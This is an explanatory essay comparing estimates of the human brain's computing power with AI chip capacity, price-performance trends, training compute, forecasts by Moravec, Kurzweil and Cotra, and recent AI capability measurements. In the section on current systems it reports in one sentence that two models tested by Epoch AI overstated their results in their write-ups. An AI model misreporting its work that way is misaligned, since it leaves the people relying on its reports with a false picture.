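| Colossus 2, 8-bit dense | Not public | 3×10^21 | 30 million | 3 million | 300,000 | 30,000 |

LineShine's figure is the speed it achieved on a standard test, while the others are theoretical peaks. Colossus 2's theoretical peak exceeds even the 2×10^21 FLOP/s that Carlsmith calculated for the brain from Beniaguev and colleagues' model of a single neuron.

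### When computers passed each estimate

The supercomputer dates below come from the TOP500 list, which ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations using 64-bit numbers. The other column uses Nvidia's list prices and rated speeds for graphics cards.

| Brain estimate | Graphics card for about $1,000 | Any machine |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | September 2018 with 8-bit numbers (RTX 2080 Ti); not yet with 32-bit numbers | 2005 (Blue Gene/L) |
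| 10^15 | January 2025 with 4-bit numbers, sparse (RTX 5080); not yet with 8-bit numbers | 2008 (Roadrunner) |
| 10^16 | Not yet | 2011 (K computer) |
| 10^17 | Not yet | 2018 (Summit) |

Moravec's 1998 forecasts did well. A supercomputer passed the computing power he thought necessary in 2005, three years earlier than he predicted, and by 2008 the fastest one had ten times that power. His date for cheap machines also holds up, though the exact year depends on precision and inflation. A card with a list price of $999 reached that power in 2018 using 8-bit numbers. The RTX 5090 reached it using 32-bit numbers in January 2025, at a price of $1,999, or about $1,000 in 1998 dollars.

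Prices have since risen. Windows Central's *Standalone RTX 5090s now cost at least $4,800* found no new RTX 5090 at the retailer Newegg for less. According to 3DTested, $1,000 bought an RTX 5080 in November 2025 but only the slower RTX 5070 Ti by February 2026. Prices rose partly because the RTX 5090's memory makes it useful for AI work as well as games. In early 2025, $2,000 bought enough computing power to reach Moravec's 10^14 operations per second with 32-bit numbers, but it no longer does.

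His 2009 revision was too pessimistic. The 10,000 MIPS he gave for a home computer seems to describe its main processor. Graphics cards costing about $300 could already do around 10^12 FLOP/s in 2008, a hundred times as much.

It is reasonable to count graphics cards' speed when the aim is brain-like work, because neural networks and image processing suit the cards very well. Graphics cards get their speed by doing the same operation on many numbers at once, so a program that can't be arranged that way gets little benefit. Moravec faced the same problem with Deep Blue, which had the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess but only about 1,000 for general use.

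Kurzweil's 1999 forecast for 2019 failed. The best graphics card at about $1,000 that year did around 2×10^14 operations a second with 8-bit numbers, a hundredth of what he predicted. The RTX 5070 Ti is still slower than his prediction, by a factor of about 30 with dense 4-bit numbers and about 450 with 32-bit numbers.

### How fast price-performance is improving

Epoch AI calculates how much computing power the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter. It multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number processed, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as eight bit-operations. After adjusting for inflation, a dollar bought 5.6×10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4×10^12 by the end of 2025. The growth rate was 49% a year (90% confidence range: 36% to 66%), which means a doubling every 1.7 years.

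Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Google's TPU v6e delivers 3.6×10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, much better than the average. But Epoch prices it at what Google pays its suppliers, which leaves out most of the profit margin included in Nvidia's prices.

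At the end-2025 average, $1,000 worth of AI chips could do about 1.8×10^14 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If the 49% annual growth continues, $1,000 will buy 10^15 around 2030 and 10^16 around 2036. It would buy Kurzweil's 2×10^16 in about 2037, or between 2035 and 2041 given the range in the growth rate, which is 16 to 22 years later than he forecast.

Longer records show faster growth. Kurzweil's 2024 book reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, or roughly 68% more each year. He plots the best machine available at each date, while Epoch averages over everything buyers bought. Grace found a tenfold improvement about every four years, or 78% a year. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, so it also misses the gains from moving to lower-precision numbers.

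Inflation makes little difference over a few years. Epoch's growth rate is 49% with an adjustment for inflation and 45% without it. But inflation has roughly halved the value of $1,000 in the 28 years since Moravec's essay.

The choice of $1,000 as the threshold affects the dates far more. Grace argued that someone would build a human-level machine by the time it cost about $1 million, because a computer that lasts three years and replaces a worker paid $50 an hour should be worth about that much. This assumes that the machine works day and night. Moravec's threshold is much stricter, since a $1,000 brain that worked 40 hours a week for a few years would cost about 16 cents an hour.

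On Epoch's figures, $1 million bought 10^17 operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's range, in early 2025 and about 1.8×10^17 by the end of that year. It does not yet buy 10^18 FLOP/s, Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a network of spiking neurons. They had expected it to do so in 2019 if they extended the price trend for supercomputers, or in 2042 if they extended the trend for ordinary computers. The current trend points to about 2030.

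In 2015, Grace also estimated the price of 10^16 FLOP/s at about $1,000 an hour. At the end of 2025, chips that could do 10^16 8-bit operations per second cost about $57,000, or just over $2 an hour if they last three years. That leaves out electricity and the rest of the computer, and part of the drop comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

All these dates are based on peak speeds. A Russian summary of Epoch's work, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports a test in which Nvidia's GB300 chip ran the language model Kimi K3 at about half the rate Epoch's performance model predicted. The human-scale brain simulation on LineShine used about 1% of the machine's capacity. At 49% growth a year, running at half of peak speed delays each date by less than two years, while running at 1% delays it by more than eleven.

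### Kurzweil's derivation of 2045

Kurzweil based his 2045 date on a comparison between all the world's computers and all its brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from his 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second, or 10^14 per dollar.
2. The world will spend at least $10^12 a year on computing by 2030, ten times as much as in 2005.
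3. Multiplying the two gives 10^26 calculations per second of new computing power each year. (Kurzweil gives a range from this figure up to 10^29.)
4. Ten billion people at 10^16 each also come to 10^26, so every year the world will add as much computing power as all human brains have.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second. At the same spending, annual production will be 10^35, a billion times the power of all human brains.
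6. Kurzweil judges that the early 2030s will not yet bring a deep enough change to count as the singularity, but that the mid-2040s will.

The spending forecast looks accurate. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), investment in AI chips and data centres alone is approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, although part of that pays for buildings and power.

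The price forecast is much too optimistic. On Epoch's trend, $1,000 will buy about 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second in 2032, a fiftieth of the 10^17 in the first step. If spending stayed at $1 trillion, annual production would match the computing power of all human brains around 2042 rather than in the early 2030s.

The fifth step requires far faster progress. For $1,000 to buy 10^26 operations a second by the mid-2040s, up from 10^17 in the early 2030s, price-performance must improve four- or fivefold every year. If it improved by 49% a year, $1,000 would buy about 3×10^17 operations a second in 2045, roughly 300 million times less than Kurzweil's forecast requires. Landauer's principle also implies that a machine doing 10^26 operations a second gives off more than two megawatts of heat if each operation erases at least 8 bits. A $1,000 computer could therefore reach that speed only if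 it computed almost reversibly, which no commercial chip does.

The choice of "a billion times" is arbitrary as well. AI Impacts does not see why producing as much computing power each year as all human brains have would not already be profoundly disruptive, and suggests the figure makes more sense as a point by which something disruptive should have happened. Kurzweil also compares the computing power produced in a year with the total in all living brains, when he should use the total stock of computers. AI Impacts considers this a minor fault because computers last only a few years.

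Kurzweil's 2001 talk used the total stock of computing power and was more accurate. He then thought that machines had a millionth of humanity's 10^26 calculations per second and would catch up around 2030. By mid-2026 the world's AI chips could do about 6×10^22 8-bit operations per second, roughly 1/1,600 of 10^26. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that their total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that rate they would reach 10^26 in about 2034. But Epoch doubts that growth like this can last, because spending would soon exceed what the economy could support unless AI greatly sped up economic growth.

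### Memory

At Moravec's one byte per synapse, a brain-scale computer also needs to hold 100 terabytes of data. That would fill the memory of 3,125 RTX 5090 cards, which would cost about $15 million. Together, the cards could do 3×10^17 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. So if every synapse must be stored, memory is by far the more expensive requirement.

Modern chips also break Moravec's rule of one megabyte of memory per MIPS. An RTX 5090 has about a three-thousandth of the memory the rule prescribes for its 32-bit speed. Moravec observed that buyers kept the ratio steady by asking whether the next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory, but designers of graphics cards and AI chips have chosen speed.

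Sharma's estimate of the brain's memory is ten times higher, at 10^15 bytes. The true requirement could also be much lower, since brain-like ability may not need a byte for every synapse. The language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has only about one main parameter for every 180 synapses.

Bandwidth is less of a problem than capacity. At Carlsmith's firing rates, synapses receive between 10^13 and 10^15 spikes a second, so fetching one byte per spike takes the same number of bytes a second. Sharma puts the B200's memory bandwidth at about 8×10^12 bytes a second and that of its successor, the R200, at 2.2×10^13. If the data arrived in perfect order, between 2 and 125 B200s would provide enough bandwidth, but holding 100 terabytes takes more than 500. Flash drives could store the same data far more cheaply but would deliver it too slowly.

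### Data traffic

In practice the data are scattered across the machine's memory, so AI Impacts also compared brains with computers by data traffic. The unit is traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a huge network that a computer can follow each second. AI Impacts counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed. It multiplied 1.8×10^14 to 3.2×10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 spikes a second and got 1.8×10^13 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS for the brain.

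In November 2025 Nvidia announced a record of 4.1×10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS) on 8,192 H100s. If performance rises in proportion to the number of chips, matching a brain on this measure would take 360 to 12,800 H100s, which cost $9 million to $330 million. Even 360 H100s have a peak of 7×10^17 operations a second, several times the top of Carlsmith's range.

By this measure, brain-scale hardware appeared only recently and still costs far more than $1,000. But the test may exaggerate the difficulty. Its networks randomly link distant parts, while most of the brain's connections are short, so a program could keep connected neurons on the same chip.

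### Power

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, compared with the brain's 20, and a data centre typically draws about twice as much power as its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Figures for OpenAI give a more direct measure. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had data centres with 1.9 gigawatts of power and the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, which performs 2×10^15 operations a second.

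| Brain estimate (8-bit operations per second) | Data-centre power | Compared with 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.6 watts | About a quarter |
| 10^14 | 56 watts | 3 times |
| 10^15 | 560 watts | 28 times |
| 10^16 | 5.6 kilowatts | 280 times |
| 10^17 | 56 kilowatts | 2,800 times |

Sharma concludes that the brain is between 30 and 3,000 times as efficient as today's AI hardware. This conclusion assumes that the brain performs at least 10^15 operations per second. With Moravec's estimate of 10^14, the difference in efficiency is small, and with the lowest estimate in Carlsmith's range, the data centre uses less power than the brain for the same amount of computation.

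Electricity is cheap enough that the gap matters little for a machine in a building. At Shiller's price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, power for 10^15 operations a second costs 11 cents an hour, and power for 10^17 costs about $11. The gap matters more for a robot that has to carry its own battery. Newer chips may not help much. Sharma finds that the R200 is rated for no more operations per joule than the B200, because its power use rose to around 2 kilowatts. The R200's main advantage is that it moves data faster.

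### How many brains the world's AI chips amount to

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold the equivalent of 12 million H100s by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Growth of 2.6-fold between mid-2025 and mid-2026 brings the total to about 31 million, or 6×10^22 8-bit operations a second. This total counts chips sold, some of which take three months or more to go into use.

Shiller projects the world's AI computing power under five scenarios. In the most cautious, companies never again improve their chips or raise production, but the total still reaches 7.8×10^22 FLOP/s by 2030 because older chips keep running. In the most optimistic, it reaches 1.06×10^24 FLOP/s. His starting figures work out to about 2.6×10^15 FLOP/s per Blackwell chip, which is close to its dense speed with 16-bit numbers, so the 2030 totals would roughly double if measured with 8-bit numbers.

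| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Brains in mid-2026 | Brains in 2030, Shiller's scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 billion | 8 billion to 106 billion |
| 10^14 | 600 million | 780 million to 11 billion |
| 10^15 | 60 million | 78 million to 1.1 billion |
| 10^16 | 6 million | 7.8 million to 106 million |
| 10^17 | 600,000 | 780,000 to 11 million |

The world's AI chips already have nearly as much computing power as all 8.1 billion human brains if the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power is right, but only as much as the brains of one large city's population if the highest is right.

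These totals assume that every chip runs at full speed on brain-like work. Shiller estimates how many AI systems might have traits such as stable goals and a consistent personality, and assumes they use only 0.001% to 10% of computing power. In the middle scenario, 0.1% of the world's capacity in 2030 would be enough for about 616,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Shiller still expects demand to limit the number of such systems more than computing power does.

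Sharma starts from electricity use and gets a lower total than Epoch, mainly because the estimate describes 2024 and allows for chips running below their peak. Data centres used an average of 47 gigawatts that year. Sharma subtracts the share used for cooling and other overheads, then assumes that AI-type work accounts for 5% to 30% of the rest and that each joule provides 10^12 FLOP. The result is 1.8×10^21 to 1.1×10^22 FLOP/s, which Sharma gives as 10^5 to 10^7 brains. The bottom of that range should be about 20,000 brains, which is 1.8×10^21 divided by Sharma's highest brain estimate, 10^17.

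AI computing now draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. All human brains together use about 160 gigawatts. Sharma also calculated that the world's entire energy supply, about 20,000 gigawatts, would support 2×10^25 FLOP/s of computing at 2026 efficiency. That is enough for two billion brains at 10^16 FLOP/s each, about a quarter of the number of people alive.

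## Whether brain-scale hardware is enough: software, training and current AI systems

In 2005, a supercomputer passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, but nobody had a program that could make it think like a person. Moravec had said AI research would have to wait until such power was cheap. In comments published with his 1998 essay, other researchers questioned whether computing power was what the field lacked.

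### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Ordinary computers became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but Moravec estimated that a typical AI program had only about 1 MIPS available throughout that period. The few AI centres of the 1950s had some of the largest computers then available. Later, funding tightened and research groups multiplied, so laboratories used better technology to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. During the 1990s, programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

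Chess was the main exception. Computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily for forty years. Moravec attributed the improvement to a few good ideas, better tuning and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a program could examine.

Robin Hanson, who later became an economist at George Mason University, asked whose computers determine the pace of AI progress. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, funders could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers. If it depends on the best machine anyone has, Moravec needed to show that nobody in AI had much more than 1 MIPS before 1990. Hanson also said that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computing power was the limit there. They worked on problems where they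 thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program, and faster computers might not help much with those.

Moravec replied that AI researchers had never been able to afford supercomputers. The special-purpose machines they did get were hard to use. In 1992 he tried to fit a robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the power of his desktop workstation. As for knowledge, he thought the founders of AI had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only conscious reasoning. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge as well as trillions of operations a second. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would speed up the collection of that knowledge.

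Moravec then worked out what would happen if fewer researchers had bigger computers. In his model, a baseline computer has 100 MIPS in year 1, full human performance needs 10^8 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. Closing this million-fold gap takes about 20 halvings. Giving each researcher *m* times as much computing power brings the date forward by log₂ *m* years.

| Researchers | Computing power for each | Year when the hardware is enough |
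|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × baseline | 20 |
| 500 | 2 × baseline | 19 |
| 125 | 8 × baseline | 17 |
| 10 | 100 × baseline | 14 |

These are only the dates when the hardware would be ready. Moravec doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many useful discoveries depend on luck. Hanson said a complete model would also need to include how many trials are required and how fast researchers with given computers get through them. Without some penalty for crowding, he added, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

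Włodzisław Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at Nicholas Copernicus University in Poland, objected that speed is only one necessary condition. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make each second, but the project achieved little. Duch thought AI still needed ways to represent complicated knowledge, time, space and common sense. Searching ahead worked for chess, but he expected Go to be much harder and everyday thinking harder still. Moravec replied that a mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, yet nobody expects a mouse to reach human intelligence. He estimated that AI researchers had been working with a hundred-millionth of the human brain's computing power.

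Each of them was partly right. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing against itself, so nobody had to write down what good players know. Language models learned a great deal of common sense from text, whereas the staff of the Cyc project had spent decades entering it by hand. Here computing power did yield knowledge, as Moravec had hoped, but only after people had put an enormous amount of text online and researchers had found learning methods that could use it.

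### From running a brain to training one

If programmers write the software by hand, no amount of computing power guarantees that they will succeed. In machine learning, they write a fairly short program that adjusts billions of parameters, and much of the remaining work is computation. The hardware argument therefore now depends on how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, and when somebody will be able to pay for it.

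Research in 2020 made this look practical. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly as training compute rises, over a more than million-fold range. Researchers can use this trend to forecast how well a model trained with more compute will predict text, but not which abilities it will have.

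The brain offers a simple comparison. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s more likely than not to be enough to match it, and a person has lived for 10^9 seconds by the age of about 32. So the computation behind an adult mind is roughly

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

Using the ends of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, the estimate of training computation runs from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. All these figures are based on the assumption that a newborn's brain is a blank network. If evolution has given babies a brain that learns quickly from few examples, a machine that starts from random settings may need far more computation.

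### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). TAI is transformative AI, which she defined as AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She used six biological comparisons, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

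| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical size, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does while growing up | 10^24 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^30 to 10^32 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network waits hours or days for feedback | 10^33 to 10^35 | 30% |
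| Neural network, long horizon | The same network waits weeks to years | 10^36 to 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | About 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Training has to repeat the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors are too low. The horizon in the three middle anchors is how long a system must act before its performance can be judged. A prediction of the next word can be checked immediately, while decisions about running a company may take months to judge. A longer horizon requires more computation per training example, so each step up in horizon multiplies the total by about a thousand. For the evolution anchor, she estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment together perform about 10^25 FLOP/s, which comes to a little more than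 10^41 FLOP over a billion years (3×10^16 seconds).

To turn these amounts into dates, she projected three trends. Better algorithms would halve the training compute needed every two to three years, the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and the largest training budget would grow from about $1 billion in 2025 towards 1% of the American economy. On those trends, the lifetime amount was almost affordable already, the short-horizon amount would become affordable in the 2030s, and the evolution amount only around 2100. Overall, she estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050, but thought the date for even odds could plausibly be 2040 or 2080 instead.

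### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the brain's power use of 20 watts can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because brains and computers turn energy into thought in such different ways, and that the same is true of operations per second. He expected the first AGI to use a method that nobody had yet found. The computation needed would depend on that method, so in his view the amount that brains or evolution used is almost no help in predicting the date. He also thought Cotra had no solid basis for assuming a steady rate of algorithmic progress, since a new kind of algorithm can suddenly cut the computation needed by a huge factor. He expected AGI before 2050.

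Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied in December 2021 that the anchors were more useful for setting bounds than for naming a year. If even the evolution anchor becomes affordable around 2100, anyone confident that transformative AI is centuries away has to explain what will go wrong. This is a good answer to people who expect very slow progress, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's main point, because an upper limit on the date doesn't show whether AGI is five years away or fifty.

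Cotra revised her middle date in 2022, to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander found that many assumptions in her report had held up well, but that the report had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which Yudkowsky had said she could not know.

### What it took to train actual models

Training a language model takes roughly 6 FLOPs for each active parameter and each token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens, so its training took about

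6 × 1.75×10^11 × 3×10^11 ≈ 3×10^23 FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to about 3×10^24 floating-point operations for training. Epoch AI has estimated that training took 2×10^25 operations for GPT-4 and 5×10^26 for xAI's Grok 4.

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. This upper bound covers all stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Vladimir Nesov commented there that the very largest models could have used more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" of them.

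The last three columns show how many human lifetimes each amount equals, for three estimates of the brain's computing power.

| Model | Training compute, FLOP | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 | Brain at 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3×10^23 | 30 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2×10^25 | 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3×10^24 | 300 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5×10^26 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 |
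| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 10,000 | Under 100 | Under 1 |

GPT-4's training used about 20 lifetimes' worth of brain computation at the middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, but the model was far from human level at many things. So either a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of 2023, or the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s. The table doesn't show which. It also omits a large difference in how people and models learn. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day has heard about 230 million by age 32, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on more than 60,000 times as many tokens.

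### How much came from better algorithms

Kaplan attributes the modest totals to algorithmic progress, which he says has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Some of his evidence compares models that are almost equal after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, gives the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same pretraining loss (their average error in predicting text), but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, which shows that a better-pretrained model can be less capable. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so the comparison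 doesn't completely separate the effects of algorithms and hardware.

The index uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the results of many tests. The model places the capability of each AI system and the difficulty of each test on the same scale. They used it to estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. As Epoch AI points out, such an index measures how hard tasks are for AI systems, not for people, so a ten-point rise has no fixed meaning in human terms.

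Other estimates of the yearly gain are much higher. One analysis, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, looks at how fast the training compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls, and a comment on it discusses figures of 16 to 26 times. The analysis leaves out models whose developers keep their training compute secret, which include many of the best.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a volunteer contest, gives a cleaner measurement because the hardware and the task stay the same. Participants compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as they can. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a factor of 33, or close to sixfold a year over roughly two years. Tricks for small models don't always work on large ones, but this rate agrees with the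 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which makes their estimate easier to believe.

Cotra assumed that the computing needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which makes algorithms four to eight times as efficient in six years. A sixfold gain every year makes them about 47,000 times as efficient. If the sixfold rate held for the whole period since 2020, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today would match one trained with about 5×10^30 FLOP using 2020 methods. That is within the range of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which she expected to become affordable in the 2030s. With a better figure for algorithms, her method would have given a date close to the present. But her anchors cover 17 powers of ten, so nearly any outcome would have been near one of them.

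How much AI progress is credited to hardware and how much to algorithms depends partly on how engineering work is counted. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Engineers have to work hard to keep that share steady as chips get faster and clusters get bigger. When they succeed, an AI company seems from outside to have made no algorithmic progress and only bought more computing power, although the new chips would have been partly wasted without the engineers' work.

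### What current systems can and can't do

The most widely quoted measure of AI's cognitive work is the length of the tasks it can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The researchers found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at roughly an hour in March 2025.

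Progress has since sped up. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. They found that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is nearly five doublings in twenty months, while the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled only about once.

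Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she reports that a model released early in the year had already reached about 12 hours. Her forecast now looks about right, though METR has since changed the tasks.

Long tasks are hard to time. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The tasks also need an answer that a computer can check. METR therefore added some tasks that call for judgement, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

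Results from real work are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that its own staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI does in practice. A 50% horizon of a few hours is far short of 27 hours, but the two figures measure different things, because real assignments are vaguer and researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI also warned that some of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks people hand over,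 according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

AI seems to be worse at having new ideas than at carrying them out. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 got 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record from March 2026. The best two achieved speedups of about 1% and 1.5%. People spend about $2,500 for each 1%, so if the model with the 1.5% speedup used its full budget, it cost more than people would have spent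 on the same improvement.

AI's role in developing new models may be changing quickly. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, some of them described ideas they had worked out with OpenAI's coding agent.

### When the people building AI expect AGI

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he has proposed is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. A system that did most office work well would not meet that standard.

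His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. According to Digg, he said in November 2026 that the chance of reaching it before 2028 was over 50%, and gave 65% as a provisional figure. Neither definition requires a body, so AGI in either sense could arrive while robots remain clumsy.

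Both men know a great deal about unreleased systems and also have a business interest in the subject. Legg has said that he settled on about 2028 for AGI more than twenty years ago, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, because he expected computing power and data to keep growing exponentially. His forecast therefore rests partly on the same argument as Kurzweil's and Moravec's, so its agreement with their dates is weaker evidence about hardware than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

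### Does hardware set the pace?

Moravec was clearly right that AI needed far more computing power than it had. One of the best supercomputers of 1998, at about 3×10^12 operations a second, would have needed around 3,000 years to train GPT-3 and around a million years to perform 10^26 operations. Nobody could have trained today's models in 1998, even with today's algorithms.

If hardware sets the pace, software should follow soon after the hardware is ready, and progress should speed up or slow down with the supply of computing power. The evidence on timing is mixed. AGI has already lagged the first supercomputer to match Moravec's estimate by more than twenty years. The first $1,000 graphics card to match it came out in 2018, so an AGI in the next few years would arrive about a decade after the hardware. Moravec always meant cheap computers, so the later date is the fairer test, and by that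 test he has done well.

The recent acceleration in AI progress fits his view less well. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before. METR also spent several weeks inside Anthropic studying its pace of progress. According to the main results, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic's models have improved at about 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence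 that METR found most informative.

Hardware still matters, because AI systems that do research run on it. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. That higher figure comes to $8.4 million a year, close to the $10 million computer that Moravec gave each of his ten researchers. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. A final training run below 10^26 FLOP may depend on earlier research that used far more computation.

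Other explanations fit the long-run record just as well. Spending on AI, the number of researchers, the amount of text online and the power of computers all rose together after about 2010, so we can't tell from the timing of AI's progress which of them mattered most. Hanson's view that knowledge was the limit fits the success of language models, which came once there was a vast supply of text to learn from. Duch's view that AI needed the right structure fits the gains from new network designs and from reinforcement learning. If money was the limit, the history would look much the same, since the same budgets pay for chips, data and people.

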